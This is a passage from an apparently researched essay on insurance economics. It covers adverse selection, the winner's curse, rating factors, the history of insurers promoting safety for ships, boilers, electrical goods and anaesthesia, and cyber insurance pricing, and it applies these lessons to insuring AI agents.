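*Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) studied a market that did unravel. Harvard University offered its employees one generous health plan and five cheaper ones with a narrower choice of doctors. About 20% of those insured chose the generous plan, partly because Harvard paid most of its extra cost. In 1995 Harvard began contributing the same amount whichever plan an employee chose. A typical single employee's yearly cost for the generous plan rose from $555 to $1,152, while the cost of the average cheaper plan rose by $144.

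The new rule eventually covered about 10,000 full-time employees, but two unions representing about 3,000 of them didn't accept it until 1996. Cutler and Reber could therefore compare employees who already faced the new prices with those who didn't. In 1995 the generous plan's share fell by four percentage points in the first group and hardly changed in the second.

The people who left the generous plan were on average four years younger than those who stayed. The plan lost money in 1995, and its insurer raised the premium by 16% after inflation. Employees who left at the end of that year had spent 20% less than the plan's average on medical care, while those who stayed had spent 11% more. By 1996 families had to pay about $2,000 more for the generous plan than for a cheaper one, up from $500 in 1994, and only 8% of employees were still in the generous plan. Harvard and the insurer then agreed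 to end it.

Cutler and Reber estimate that the harm to employees from losing a plan they valued was equivalent to 2% to 4% of insurance spending. The reform also made insurers compete harder, which cut Harvard's premiums by 5% to 8%, mostly by reducing insurers' profits. Harvard gained overall because these savings exceeded the harm from losing its best plan.

The plan failed partly because neither its price nor Harvard's contribution varied with age, even though everyone involved could see the employees' ages. An insurer that ignores useful information can lose its low-risk customers, just as an insurer without that information can.

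Such spirals don't always end in collapse. The Incidental Economist's *Not all adverse selection leads to a death spiral* gives one reason, drawn from earlier work by the economists Roger Feldman and Bryan Dowd. People who leave a generous plan are healthier than those who stay, but often sicker than members of the cheap plan they join. They raise the cheap plan's costs too, so the price gap between the plans may stop growing.

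Adverse selection can also reduce the number of insurers. Kong, Layton and Shepard (2023) argue in *Adverse Selection and (un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets* that insurers cut prices to attract low-risk customers, who tend to shop around, until prices no longer cover average costs. Some insurers then have to leave the market, even where subsidies or mandates keep customers buying insurance.

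### When buyers of more cover are not worse risks

If adverse selection is common, people who buy more insurance should have more claims than others who face the same prices. Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié looked for this pattern in French motor insurers' claims records from 1990. Their test, as Finkelstein and McGarry (2006) describe it in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, uses one equation to predict who buys more cover and another to predict who has an accident, both based on the facts insurers use to set prices. If drivers know something more about their own risk and act on it, those who buy more cover than predicted should also have more accidents than predicted.

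In a 2000 study, Chiappori and Salanié found no such relationship. Studies of motor insurance in other countries have had mixed results. Insurers may already ask about most of what matters, or new drivers may know no more about their own skill than insurers do. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because moral hazard could also produce it.

A third possibility is that the customers who buy more cover include both worse risks and unusually cautious people. Finkelstein and McGarry tested this in US insurance for long-term care, such as a stay in a nursing home. They used a survey of about 5,000 people with an average age of 78, of whom 11% had this insurance. Each person had estimated their own chance of moving to a nursing home within five years. The average estimate was 18%, and 16% moved to one in that time.

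Finkelstein and McGarry compared these answers with the predictions of an actuarial model that many insurers use. The model predicted better, but people still had information that it left out. Among people with the same predicted risk, those who rated their own chance 10 percentage points higher were about 0.4 points more likely to enter a nursing home and 1 point more likely to have insurance. This is what the theory of adverse selection predicts. Yet insured people were no more likely than uninsured people to enter a nursing home.

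Cautious behaviour seems to account for part of the difference. People who always wore a seat belt were about 5 percentage points more likely to have insurance than others with the same predicted risk, and 3 points less likely to enter a nursing home. People who had more of the recommended medical checks showed a similar pattern. Economists call it advantageous selection when the customers who want more insurance are better risks than the insurer expects. However, when the comparison included everything on insurers' application forms, the links between caution and nursing home entry became too small to distinguish from chance.

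*Preference Heterogeneity and Insurance Markets* reports the same link between caution and insurance in five US markets, including life insurance and private health insurance, where people who take more risks are less likely to hold cover.

### Applicants whom insurers turn away

Studies of policyholders can miss adverse selection if insurers have already refused the people who would cause it. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, notes that the four largest US health insurers rejected one in seven individual applications between 2007 and 2009. The rejected applicants were usually more likely to need care than others, but that alone doesn't explain why insurers refused them instead of charging them more.

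Hendren's explanation is that at any price a customer might accept, riskier people with the same visible condition would buy too. Among the ten firms, if the one with a $60,000 expected loss buys, the four riskier ones will too, and the five will have an average expected loss of $80,000. The $60,000 firm would then have to pay 33% more than its own expected loss, but it will pay at most 25% more, so it doesn't buy. The $70,000 firm would have to pay only 21% more, so it stays. If no customer will pay the extra cost of the riskier people who would also buy, an insurer cannot profit from any policy or menu of policies.

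To test this, Hendren used a survey from 1993 to 2008 in which older Americans estimated their chances of entering a nursing home, becoming too ill to work normally, or dying. He used insurers' internal guidelines to identify the people insurers would have rejected. In all three markets, these people's estimates helped predict what happened to them, even after Hendren accounted for the facts insurers could see. The table shows how much more than the cost of their own claims people would have to pay, at minimum, for a market to exist.

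| Type of insurance | People insurers would reject | People insurers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 82% | 16% |
| Disability | 66% | 7% |
| Life | 42% | 35% |

The figures for accepted people are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier research suggests that most 65-year-olds would pay no more than about 60% extra for long-term care insurance, so 82% is high enough to explain why insurers sell none to the rejected group. The evidence for life insurance is much weaker, because the difference between 42% and 35% could easily be due to chance.

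Hendren sums up the finding as "there is one way to be healthy, but many (unobservable) ways to be sick". For example, someone who has had a stroke may know whether their children will care for them at home, but the insurer has no good way to check.

Hendren also disputes Finkelstein and McGarry's explanation. In Hendren's data, only people whom insurers would reject had useful private knowledge about their chance of needing a nursing home, so rejections alone could prevent adverse selection, even without cautious customers. Finkelstein and McGarry had limited their sample to wealthy people healthy enough to qualify for insurance, and their estimates of private knowledge changed little but became less certain. Both explanations could be partly true.

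### When customers know more, and when nobody knows

Adverse selection requires customers to know something about their risk that the price doesn't reflect, and to act on it when they buy. Their knowledge can be imprecise. Rothschild and Stiglitz imagine drivers who sometimes drink too much and don't know how alcohol affects their own driving, but know that they belong to a riskier group. Customers also don't have to predict better than the insurer overall. In the nursing home study they predicted worse, but they had some information that the insurer lacked.

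An AI developer could easily have such information. It may have test results showing that its agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, or a log of incidents that never led to a claim. A deployer may know that the employees who are supposed to check the agent's work rarely do. If these firms buy high limits while firms with cleaner records buy little or no coverage, the insurer will face adverse selection.

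There is some evidence that underwriters overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed that their policyholders managed this risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But the surveys covered different groups, and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", so the comparison doesn't show how much firms are hiding from insurers or whether this affects the insurance they buy.

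A developer may also not know its own risk. Its tests may not resemble the way customers use the product, and a new model may fail in ways that don't appear in the developer's old logs. The insurer and the developer are then equally uninformed, which causes a different problem. In Akerlof's model, cars sell if buyers and sellers have the same estimates of their quality, because owners of good cars don't know they should hold out for more.

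Suppose the ten firms know only an estimate of their average expected loss, $55,000. Each will pay up to $68,750, so all ten buy insurance at $55,000, and the insurer breaks even if the estimate is right. But if everyone is wrong and the average is really $80,000, the insurer loses $250,000 a year, even though safe and risky firms alike bought insurance. The safest firm also gets no discount, because all ten pay the same price.

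The two problems need different remedies. If a developer is hiding bad test results, an insurer can ask for them, or offer better terms to firms that reveal theirs. If nobody has run the right tests, someone has to do the research first. Testing can even make things worse if only the customer sees the results. If each of the ten firms learned its own expected loss but the insurer didn't, the number of insured firms would fall from ten to four.

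Advantageous selection may also occur in AI insurance. Companies that test their agents carefully may also want more insurance, while reckless ones may not bother to buy it. Some firms may buy cover because a client's contract requires it, in which case insurers can infer little from the purchase about what the firm knows of its own risk. To find out whether adverse or advantageous selection is stronger, insurers would have to compare the claims of firms that bought more and less cover at the same price.

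### The insurers' winner's curse

Competition can hurt insurers even when customers know nothing about their own risk that insurers don't. Suppose several insurers quote for the same firm, whose true expected loss is $50,000. Each insurer's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $40,000 and $60,000, so the estimates are right on average. If each insurer quotes its own estimate and the firm takes the lowest quote, the winner will usually have guessed too low, a problem called the winner's curse.

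When *n* insurers make independent estimates, the lowest averages $40,000 + $20,000/(*n* + 1), which is about $46,700 for two insurers, $44,000 for four and $42,000 for nine. To break even, four competing insurers would each have to add $6,000 to their estimates, and nine would each have to add $8,000. An insurer that doesn't make this correction will win a lot of business but lose money on it.

Something similar happened to another of Harvard's health plans. According to Cutler and Reber, the BayState plan lowered its premium in 1995 to compete under the new rules, without reducing its costs. It lost money and raised the premium by 16% the next year. Two-thirds of its members then left, and they were healthier than the plan's average member, having used 23% fewer medical services. The case is only a rough match, since BayState may have cut its premium to gain customers rather than because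 it misjudged their costs.

An insurer with poor information is especially exposed when a rival has better information. Suppose one insurer charges each of the ten firms $55,000, while another can tell the safer five from the riskier five and charges $45,000 for each safer firm and $85,000 for each riskier one. The $40,000 and $50,000 firms choose the better-informed insurer. The five riskiest choose the first insurer, which collects $275,000 from them and expects to pay $400,000 in claims.

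More accurate estimates reduce the winner's curse. If the four insurers' estimates were all within $2,500 of the truth, the lowest would average $48,500, and each insurer would have to add only $1,500. In most kinds of insurance, a company can improve its estimates by collecting claims data for many years. Trout and colleagues expect the advantage of having this data to fade quickly for AI agents, because old claims soon go out of date.

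## How have insurers told good risks from bad ones?

Insurers can rarely see how careful a customer is, so they set prices using rating factors, which are facts they can observe, such as a building's age or a driver's mileage. Ignoring an important factor can ruin an insurer. Nineteenth-century "assessment societies" sold life insurance at prices that did not depend on age and failed, according to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005), which guides American actuaries on sorting customers into classes.

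### What makes a rating factor usable

A rating factor has to predict losses. Actuaries usually show this with claims data, but their professional standard also lets them rely on expert opinion, and sometimes on common sense. For example, they don't need a study to show that people with very poor eyesight are riskier drivers.

A rating factor can predict losses without causing them, so requiring customers to change it may not prevent any losses. Suppose shops with tidy stockrooms have fewer fires, but only because the careful managers who keep them tidy also remember to turn off the heaters. An insurer can reasonably charge tidy shops less. But if it made every shop tidy its stockroom, the careless managers would still leave the heaters on.

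The insurer must also be able to check the factor, and the customer must not be able to fake it easily. The standard gives the example of blindness, which is too vague to use, whereas an optician can measure "vision corrected to no better than 20/100". Tidiness is too easy to fake if managers can clear the stockroom the day before an inspection. Checking also has to be cheap compared with the difference it makes to the price, so a $2,000 inspection isn't worthwhile if it changes the estimate of expected loss by $500.

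A factor that an insurer uses to judge risk should stay much the same until the policy ends. Sprinklers that work in January will probably work in December, but a shop can replace its best manager or its software in a week. An insurer can check changeable factors more often or require the customer to report changes.

Finally, the factor must be lawful. A 2011 ruling by the European Union's top court stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums, even though young men have more serious car accidents. In the United States, NAIC's *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft paper by state regulators, concludes that rates should reflect the expected future cost of risk in the state where the insurer writes the policy. By that standard, an insurer that has had heavy losses in a disaster-prone state should not recover them from homeowners in a safer one.

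### Class, schedule, experience and usage

Insurers use rating factors in several ways, often in the same policy.

| Method | What the price depends on |
|---|---|
| Class rating | The group the customer belongs to, such as hardware shops |
| Schedule rating | Credits and debits for the customer's own features, such as sprinklers |
| Experience rating | The customer's own past claims |
| Usage-based rating | Measured activity, such as miles driven, and sometimes how the customer behaves |

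The chain of ten hardware shops from earlier sells $10 million of goods a year (the figures here are invented). At the class rate of $6 per $1,000 of sales, its annual premium is $60,000. An underwriter gives a 12% credit for sprinklers and 2% for staff training, and adds 4% for cluttered aisles. The net credit of 10% reduces the premium to $54,000.

The insurer then looks at the chain's claims. An average chain of this size would have cost it $120,000 over the last three years, but this one cost only $60,000. If the insurer gives the chain's own record a credibility of 0.2, the adjustment is

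0.2 × (60,000 / 120,000) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9

and the premium falls to $48,600.

In that calculation, the chain benefits twice from its sprinklers, because they probably helped to keep its claims low. The insurer could avoid this by comparing the chain's claims with the claims it would expect from a chain with the same features. The 10% credit implies expected claims of $108,000, so the adjustment is about 0.911 and the premium is $49,200.

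Usage-based rating is most familiar from car insurance. Suppose the chain has two delivery vans, one driven 5,000 miles a year and the other 25,000. A class rate might be $1,500 for each. If the insurer instead charges $600 plus 6 cents a mile, the premiums are $900 and $2,100. The insurer collects the same total, but the van driven less no longer subsidises the other.

Motor insurers can learn more about a driver through telematics, in which a phone or a device in the car records mileage, speed, hard braking and the time of day. These records are harder to fake than a driver's own account, and the insurer doesn't have to wait for accidents to judge the risk. Monitoring can also change how people drive. The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a voluntary programme at a large US insurer and estimated in 2021 that drivers were about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them.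 Drivers who expect a good score are also more likely to sign up, so a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would exaggerate the effect of monitoring.

### Grading a town's fire protection

A house is less likely to burn down if a well-equipped fire engine can reach it quickly and find enough water. An insurer could not afford to inspect the fire service for every house it covers, so most US property insurers use grades from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also writes the standard policy wording described earlier. ISO grades more than 39,000 areas, from class 1 (the best) to class 10 (below the minimum criteria), according to its *How the PPC Program Works*.

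The grades come from the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule (FSRS), which awards up to 105.5 points. ISO's *Items Considered in the FSRS* lists what earns points.

| Area | Maximum points | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency communications | 10 | Call handlers (4), emergency reporting (3), dispatch circuits (3) |
| Fire department | 50 | Personnel (15), deployment (10), training (9) |
| Water supply | 40 | Water available compared with water needed (30) |
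| Community risk reduction | 5.5 | Fire code enforcement (2.2), public education (2.2) |

ISO's field representatives do most of the checking. They read training records, check that the fire department tests its pumps, and count the hydrants within 1,000 feet of representative locations, according to ISO's *Fire Suppression Rating Schedule (FSRS) Overview*. For some items, a town can earn points for results instead of equipment. For example, it can get its deployment points either by having enough of its area within 1.5 miles of a fire engine and 2.5 miles of a ladder truck, or by showing from dispatch records that its crews arrive on time.

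In North Carolina, the state fire marshal's office (NC OSFM) does the scoring. Its conversion table gives class 1 to scores of 90 or more, class 2 to scores in the 80s, and so on down to class 10 for scores below 10. Towns must also meet minimum criteria for some classes.

Suppose a town earns 8 points for communications, 40 for its fire department, 16 for water and 3 for risk reduction. Its total of 67 would put it in class 4. But the town has 80% of the available fire department points and only 40% of the water points. ISO lowers the total in such cases, because good fire crews can do little without water. A deduction of more than seven points would drop the town to class 5.

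Each insurer decides how to use the class when setting premiums. MTAS's *Importance of Insurance Ratings*, written by a University of Tennessee service that advises towns, gives a rough guide. A homeowner who would pay $1,000 for fire insurance in class 10, the worst class, would pay $930 in class 9, $720 in class 8, $650 in class 6, $580 in class 3 and $530 in class 1. Arizona DIFI's *Data and Charts*, from the state's insurance regulator, notes that insurers typically will not cover class 10 homes.

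### Do the grades predict fires?

ISO's *How prepared is your local fire department?* reports that fire losses per $1,000 of insured property are at least twice as high in the worst-graded communities as in the best. ISO sells the grades, and its comparison doesn't show how losses vary among the classes in between.

*Fire Protection Classifications for Homeowners Insurance* (VonSeggern, Feldmeier and colleagues, 1996) tested fire protection classes against insurance claims in Michigan. The classes separated places with good fire protection from places with little or none. But within classes 3 to 6, which included the larger communities and most metropolitan areas, places in worse classes did not tend to have higher losses.

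This matters because most graded places can be in those middle classes. Of the 838 Tennessee communities that MTAS lists for 2022, 629, or 75%, were in classes 3 to 6. The prices in its guide partly reflect the weakness. Moving from class 9 to class 8 saves $210 on the $1,000 policy, while moving from class 6 to class 3 saves only $70. The Michigan test is also old, and ISO revised the schedule in 2013.

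VonSeggern and colleagues proposed combining the grades with each town's own fire losses. A town with 683 fire claims would get full credibility, and one with 171 would get a credibility of about 0.5. In a sample of fifteen communities, the method produced seven groups, with rates from 10% below average to 10% above. For homeowners insurance, ISO did not apply the schedule to cities of more than 250,000 people, so Detroit already had a rate based on its own losses.

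They also pointed out that a town might improve its class without reducing its losses. For example, it could earn more points by buying another fire engine, even if repairing run-down neighbourhoods would prevent more fires. An insurer can discover this by comparing towns' classes with their claims, but a small town may have too few fires for anyone to notice.

### Grading how well towns enforce building codes

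ISO runs a similar programme for building codes, the Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule. A town's building official fills in a questionnaire, then goes through it with a field representative who asks for supporting documents. ISO's *BCEGS Classifications and Survey Process* lists permits, plan reviews, inspections and staff training among the items reviewed. ISO then gives the town a score from 0 to 100 and converts it to a class from 1 to 10.

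Insurers can then give discounts by band. ISO's suggested credits apply to classes 1–3, 4–7, 8–9 and 10, according to MTAS's *ISO-Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule*, so a town that improves from class 7 to class 4 gets no larger credit. A building's grade depends on the town's rating in the year it was built. Better enforcement today therefore does not lower the price of insuring an old house, which is sensible because it does not make the house stronger.

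The evidence that good codes reduce damage is strong. Florida adopted a strict statewide code after Hurricane Andrew revealed decades of poor construction. In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) used ten years of insurance claims and found that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72% and saved $6 for every $1 it added to building costs. This is evidence for the state's code, but it does not show how much insurers' discounts contributed.

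Research on the grades comes closer to answering that question. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* cites earlier work by Czajkowski and Simmons linking better grades to 10% to 20% lower hail losses in Missouri. Wharton (2019) reports that strong, well-enforced local codes in Florida reduced losses beyond the effect of the statewide code. The grades therefore seem to reflect real differences in risk, but the studies don't establish that towns improved their enforcement to get cheaper insurance.

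### Ships: Lloyd's Register

Marine underwriters in eighteenth-century London often had to insure ships they had never seen. A rotten hull or worn rigging could sink a ship, and its owner knew far more about both than the underwriter did. Customers of Lloyd's coffee house, where underwriters met, formed a society to share the cost of finding out what condition ships were in. The society's oldest surviving register of ships dates from 1764.

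Surveyors gave each hull a letter and the ship's equipment a separate grade. By the 1770s the best rating was A1. Underwriters could look up a ship's rating before quoting a premium. A good rating generally meant a lower premium or easier access to cover, though the price also depended on the voyage, the season and the cargo.

The early system also shows how a bad rating factor can do harm. From the late 1790s, the register based a ship's class largely on its age and where it was built. Shipowners objected and started a rival register in 1799. Under the age rule, even a well-built ship lost its top class after a set number of years, so owners had little reason to pay for better construction. In 1836 a parliamentary committee on shipwrecks blamed this system for encouraging badly built ships, and blamed insurance for making owners less concerned about losing their ships.

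The two registers had merged in 1834 to form Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, which published rules for building and maintaining ships and employed surveyors to apply them. The register clearly helped underwriters tell safer ships from riskier ones. Ships later became much safer, but charts, lighthouses and engines also improved, iron and steel replaced wood, and Parliament began to require load lines to prevent overloading. The surveyors' contribution is difficult to separate from these changes, so the number of shipwrecks the register prevented is unknown.

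### Boilers: Hartford Steam Boiler

Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. In April 1865 an explosion aboard the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi killed more than 1,000 people. Many thought such explosions were mysterious or unavoidable, but a group of engineers and businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, believed regular inspection could prevent most of them. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

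The company's own inspectors examined boilers before it insured them and at intervals afterwards. They looked for corrosion, cracks, faulty gauges and stuck safety valves. They could require repairs or a lower working pressure, and an owner who refused could lose the insurance. Boiler insurers often spent more on inspections than on claims, so customers paid largely for prevention and benefited mainly from having fewer explosions.

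Insurers had their most direct influence on safety with boilers, because an inspector who found a cracked boiler could have it repaired before it burst. But the owners of insured boilers were probably more careful to begin with, so comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones would overstate the effect of insurance. Even with insurance, hundreds of American boilers still exploded each year in the early twentieth century. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state adopted its own boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a model code in 1914, which many states and cities later adopted.

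Explosions then became much rarer. By that time engineers were using better steel and stronger joints, and many factories were replacing their own boilers with electricity from power stations. Insurers contributed by showing that inspection worked and helping to develop the rules, but the later decline also depended on laws that covered uninsured boilers.

### Electrical equipment: Underwriters Laboratories

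Electric lighting brought a new fire hazard into buildings full of wood and cloth. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical equipment. UL wrote standards for each type of product, tested samples and let manufacturers put its mark on products that passed.

Compliance was voluntary, but Trout and colleagues describe how, in practice, the mark came to determine whether insurers would cover something and whether shops would stock it. Manufacturers therefore had an incentive to comply mainly to reach customers, and less to get a discount on their own insurance. Electrical codes later turned some of these private standards into legal requirements, for example by requiring certain building materials to carry approval from a recognised organisation such as UL.

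Trout and colleagues cite the arc-fault circuit interrupter as evidence that the standards save lives. This device cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a wire. UL studied the technology in 1995 and published a standard in late 1996, and the US electrical code required the devices starting with its 1999 edition. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

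The devices probably explain only part of that fall. The code applied mainly to new construction, and at first only to bedroom circuits. Suppose that a quarter of homes had full protection by 2019, which is probably generous, and that it prevented half of their electrical fires. Electrical fires would then have fallen by 12.5%, less than half of the actual fall. The effect would be smaller still if new homes, with new wiring, already had fewer electrical fires than old ones.

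Insurers' share of the credit is smaller still, because UL no longer depended on their money by the 1990s. Helping to create an organisation that was still writing useful standards a century later was a considerable achievement, but counting the fires prevented by a device from 1996 doesn't measure it.

### Anaesthesia: learning from old claims

In the early 1980s, anaesthesiologists were about 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for about 11% of the money paid for injuries to patients. A few minutes without oxygen to the brain could kill a patient or cause permanent damage, and lead to a very large claim.

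In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project. Malpractice insurers let it use their files on closed claims, and practising anaesthesiologists read them and recorded what had gone wrong. Many of the worst injuries involved breathing problems, for example when a tube was placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe. In an early analysis of more than 1,000 claims, the reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented almost a third of the injuries.

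The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted monitoring standards in 1986. From 1990 these included pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger. Some malpractice insurers gave discounts to doctors and hospitals that applied the standards. By the mid-2000s, anaesthesiologists were paying less for malpractice insurance, adjusted for inflation, than they had twenty years earlier.

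Trout and colleagues credit the project with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. The best-known figures come from the US Institute of Medicine, which reported in 1999 that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from 2 in 10,000 operations in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. Other researchers doubt the fall was so large. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthesiologist, reviewed the evidence in 2002 and put the modern rate at about 1 in 13,000. The studies defined an anaesthetic death differently and covered different patients, so their rates are hard to compare.

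It is also unclear how much the monitors contributed. In a trial published in 1993, Danish researchers led by Jakob Møller randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without pulse oximetry. Doctors using oximetry noticed low oxygen far more often, but their patients had about as many complications after surgery as the other patients. Deaths from anaesthesia were too rare for even a trial this large to rule out a benefit. In 2006 Frederick Cheney, who had helped start the Closed Claims Project, and his colleagues examined its claims from 1975 to 2000. The share involving death or brain damage fell by roughly half, but the decline was gradual and did not seem to follow the spread of the new monitors.

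The project can also account for only part of the improvement. Harvard's teaching hospitals introduced monitoring standards in 1985, and national standards followed in 1986, before the project had published its main findings. The project probably helped persuade doctors to accept the standards and improve them, but safer drugs and better training were helping at the same time. The doctors' society did most of the safety work, while insurers supplied the claims files and charged high premiums that gave doctors a strong reason to study them.

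### How much credit insurers deserve

The percentage of losses that insurers prevented can't be calculated from these histories, because that would require knowing how many ships would have sunk, or patients died, if insurers had done nothing. The case that insurers had a direct effect is strongest for boiler inspection. Anaesthesia has the best data, but the case for crediting insurers is weakest there.

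Advocates sometimes credit insurers with far too much. In the opinion piece *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who work at or advise AIUC, write that US insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and that its work contributed to a 90% drop in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But there were about 24 deaths per 100 million miles in 1921, 5 in 1960 and 1.5 in 2000, so more than four-fifths of the fall had happened by the time the institute was a year old. The institute may well have contributed to the rest, along with seat belts, better roads, federal rules and laws against drunk driving.

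In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurers' inspections and discounts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout argues that insurers can help most where other incentives are weak, for instance when a firm is too small to pay for the damage it might cause. They can add less when a product injures its own buyers, because dangerous products already lose customers.

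Sceptics of this kind of private regulation can point to insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or that encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. The age rule for ships is another example. Insurers had a financial interest in getting the rule right, yet their register kept for more than thirty years a rule that rewarded poor construction.

### What made these hazards easier to insure

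Ships, boilers and electrical goods changed slowly enough for a surveyor's experience to remain useful. Inspectors could examine them directly, and what they found usually stayed true for months or years. Many units were also similar, so an inspector who found a crack in one boiler knew where to look in the next. Anaesthesia is a partial exception, because the reviewers read files instead of watching operations. But a lack of oxygen harms patients in much the same way from year to year, and anyone can check whether an operating theatre has a monitor.

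Standards took decades to develop when people had to build the institutions first. Seventy years passed between the earliest surviving ship register and the rules of 1834, and 48 years between the founding of Hartford Steam Boiler and the engineers' model code. Standards could develop much faster when an established organisation already existed. The arc-fault device went from UL's study to the national electrical code in four years, and pulse oximetry became standard about five years after the Closed Claims Project began. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that standards for AI agents would have to change far faster than that, because developers continuously modify their products and customers keep finding new uses for them.

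## What happened when insurers priced cyber risk?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, data theft and failures of a firm's computer systems. It is the closest precedent for AI insurance because software changes constantly and attackers adapt when firms improve their defences. Insurers have sold it for almost thirty years, which is long enough to see whether they learned to charge careful firms less than careless ones.

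### Breach notices and early policies

One of the first cyber policies, underwritten by American International Group in 1997, started at $2,500 a year. Firms with a certificate from a computer security association got 25% off, according to a book summary by getAbstract. So insurers tried to reward good security from the start, although they had no claims data to check whether certified firms were safer.

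Demand for cyber insurance grew after California passed a law in 2002 that made companies tell people when someone stole their personal information. Many of those people sued. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff attribute this growth to the lawsuits. They cite a 2015 survey in which the average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal expenses, $990,000 for detection and investigation, and $170,000 for notifying people.

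The notification laws also gave insurers some data. Companies had to report stolen personal information but could keep most other attacks secret, so early policies mainly covered data breaches.

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to grow the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, offer discounts for them, and update their advice every year, much faster than a regulator could change a rule.

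### What insurers asked, and how they set prices

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined what insurers were doing in practice, using 235 filings they had made to regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. (Sasha Romanosky later co-wrote the report by Trout and colleagues.) Many filings were incomplete, but together they contained 34 different security questionnaires and 69 rate schedules, the formulas that insurers use to calculate premiums.

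The typical questionnaire had 26 questions and the longest had almost 70. Nearly all included questions about past incidents, and most covered defences such as antivirus software and firewalls. Fewer covered two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Few insurers asked about the layout of the firm's network, and only one asked how much the firm spent on security. Insurers that asked about a firm's security policy usually asked whether it had one, and seldom what was in it.

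The rate schedules varied more than the questionnaires.

| How the insurer set the premium | Rate schedules |
|---|---|
| One flat rate for every customer | 15 |
| Flat rates for a few broad hazard groups | 4 |
| Base rate adjusted for factors such as size, industry and limit | 11 |
| The same, plus adjustments for security | 39 |

Thirty of the 69 schedules therefore took no account of a firm's security. Insurers aimed the flat rates at small businesses, where the amounts involved were small. One insurer estimated a 0.2% annual chance of a computer attack and an average cost of $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60 a year. It charged $153 after adding its loading.

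Slides by Romanosky and colleagues from an earlier stage of the study reproduce parts of some schedules and show how much each factor could matter.

| Factor | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's assets | $5,000 (up to $100 million) | $45,000 (up to $100 billion) | 9.0 |
| Policy limit | × 1 ($1 million) | × 8.925 ($25 million) | 8.9 |
| Industry | × 0.85 (accountants, for example) | × 1.20 (health care, for example) | 1.4 |
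| Has a security policy and reviews it every year | × 0.80 (yes to both) | × 1.20 (no to both) | 1.5 |

A firm's size and coverage limit affected its premium most. But two answers about its security policy could change the price slightly more than its industry did, and insurers multiplied several such factors together. If three security factors had this range, a firm rated worst on all three would pay 3.4 times as much as a firm of the same size rated best. The formulas therefore allowed premiums to vary widely.

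The information behind these rates was weak. A firm could get the best rate on the last line by writing a document and rereading it once a year, even if its employees didn't follow it. The study also couldn't show how often underwriters gave the full discount, or whether firms that received it had fewer claims.

Insurers had little basis for their cyber prices. In the 56 filings that explained where prices came from, common sources were competitors' rates, outside surveys and the underwriters' own judgement. One insurer told regulators that "we have not experienced any claims over the past three years". Another used ten years of claims from liability insurance for people who manage money for others to estimate how its cyber claims would change, because the two types of insurance had similar limits.

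For a long time, insurers made money on cyber insurance despite knowing so little about the risk. Trout gives a loss ratio of 32.4% for 2017, even though that was the year of NotPetya, destructive malware that caused about $3 billion of insured losses worldwide. Barrineau, Dos Santos and Shirley write in *Buyers Must Prepare and Beware* that an insurer's representative reportedly told a private forum in Washington that cyber insurance was making "a ton of money" and that insurers were "not presently interested in definitizing actuarial data".

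### The ransomware losses

Claims for ransomware, malicious software that locks a firm's files until the firm pays, rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. US cyber insurers' loss ratio climbed to about two-thirds in 2020 and 2021. Insurers had not expected this. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also cut coverage limits for some industries, including health care and education, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Insurance*.

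According to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), US-based insurers collected $2.75 billion from 4.02 million cyber policies in 2020, or about $685 each. In 2022 they collected $7.26 billion from 3.91 million policies, or about $1,856 each. Part of the increase per policy may come from customers buying larger policies, since more than half of cyber policies are small additions to other insurance.

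Insurers could have demanded better security much earlier, but customers and their brokers looked for the underwriters with the lowest prices and standards, as Woods explains in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*. An insurer that understood security therefore had little chance to use its knowledge. If it had insisted on two-factor authentication in 2016, it would mostly have lost customers to an insurer that didn't. Ransomware changed this by making it expensive to insure customers without asking about their security.

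### Required controls and outside scans

After the losses, insurers began to refuse cover to firms without certain defences. Trout says they reached a consensus on two: multifactor authentication, which includes two-factor authentication, and endpoint detection, software that monitors each computer for signs of an intruder.

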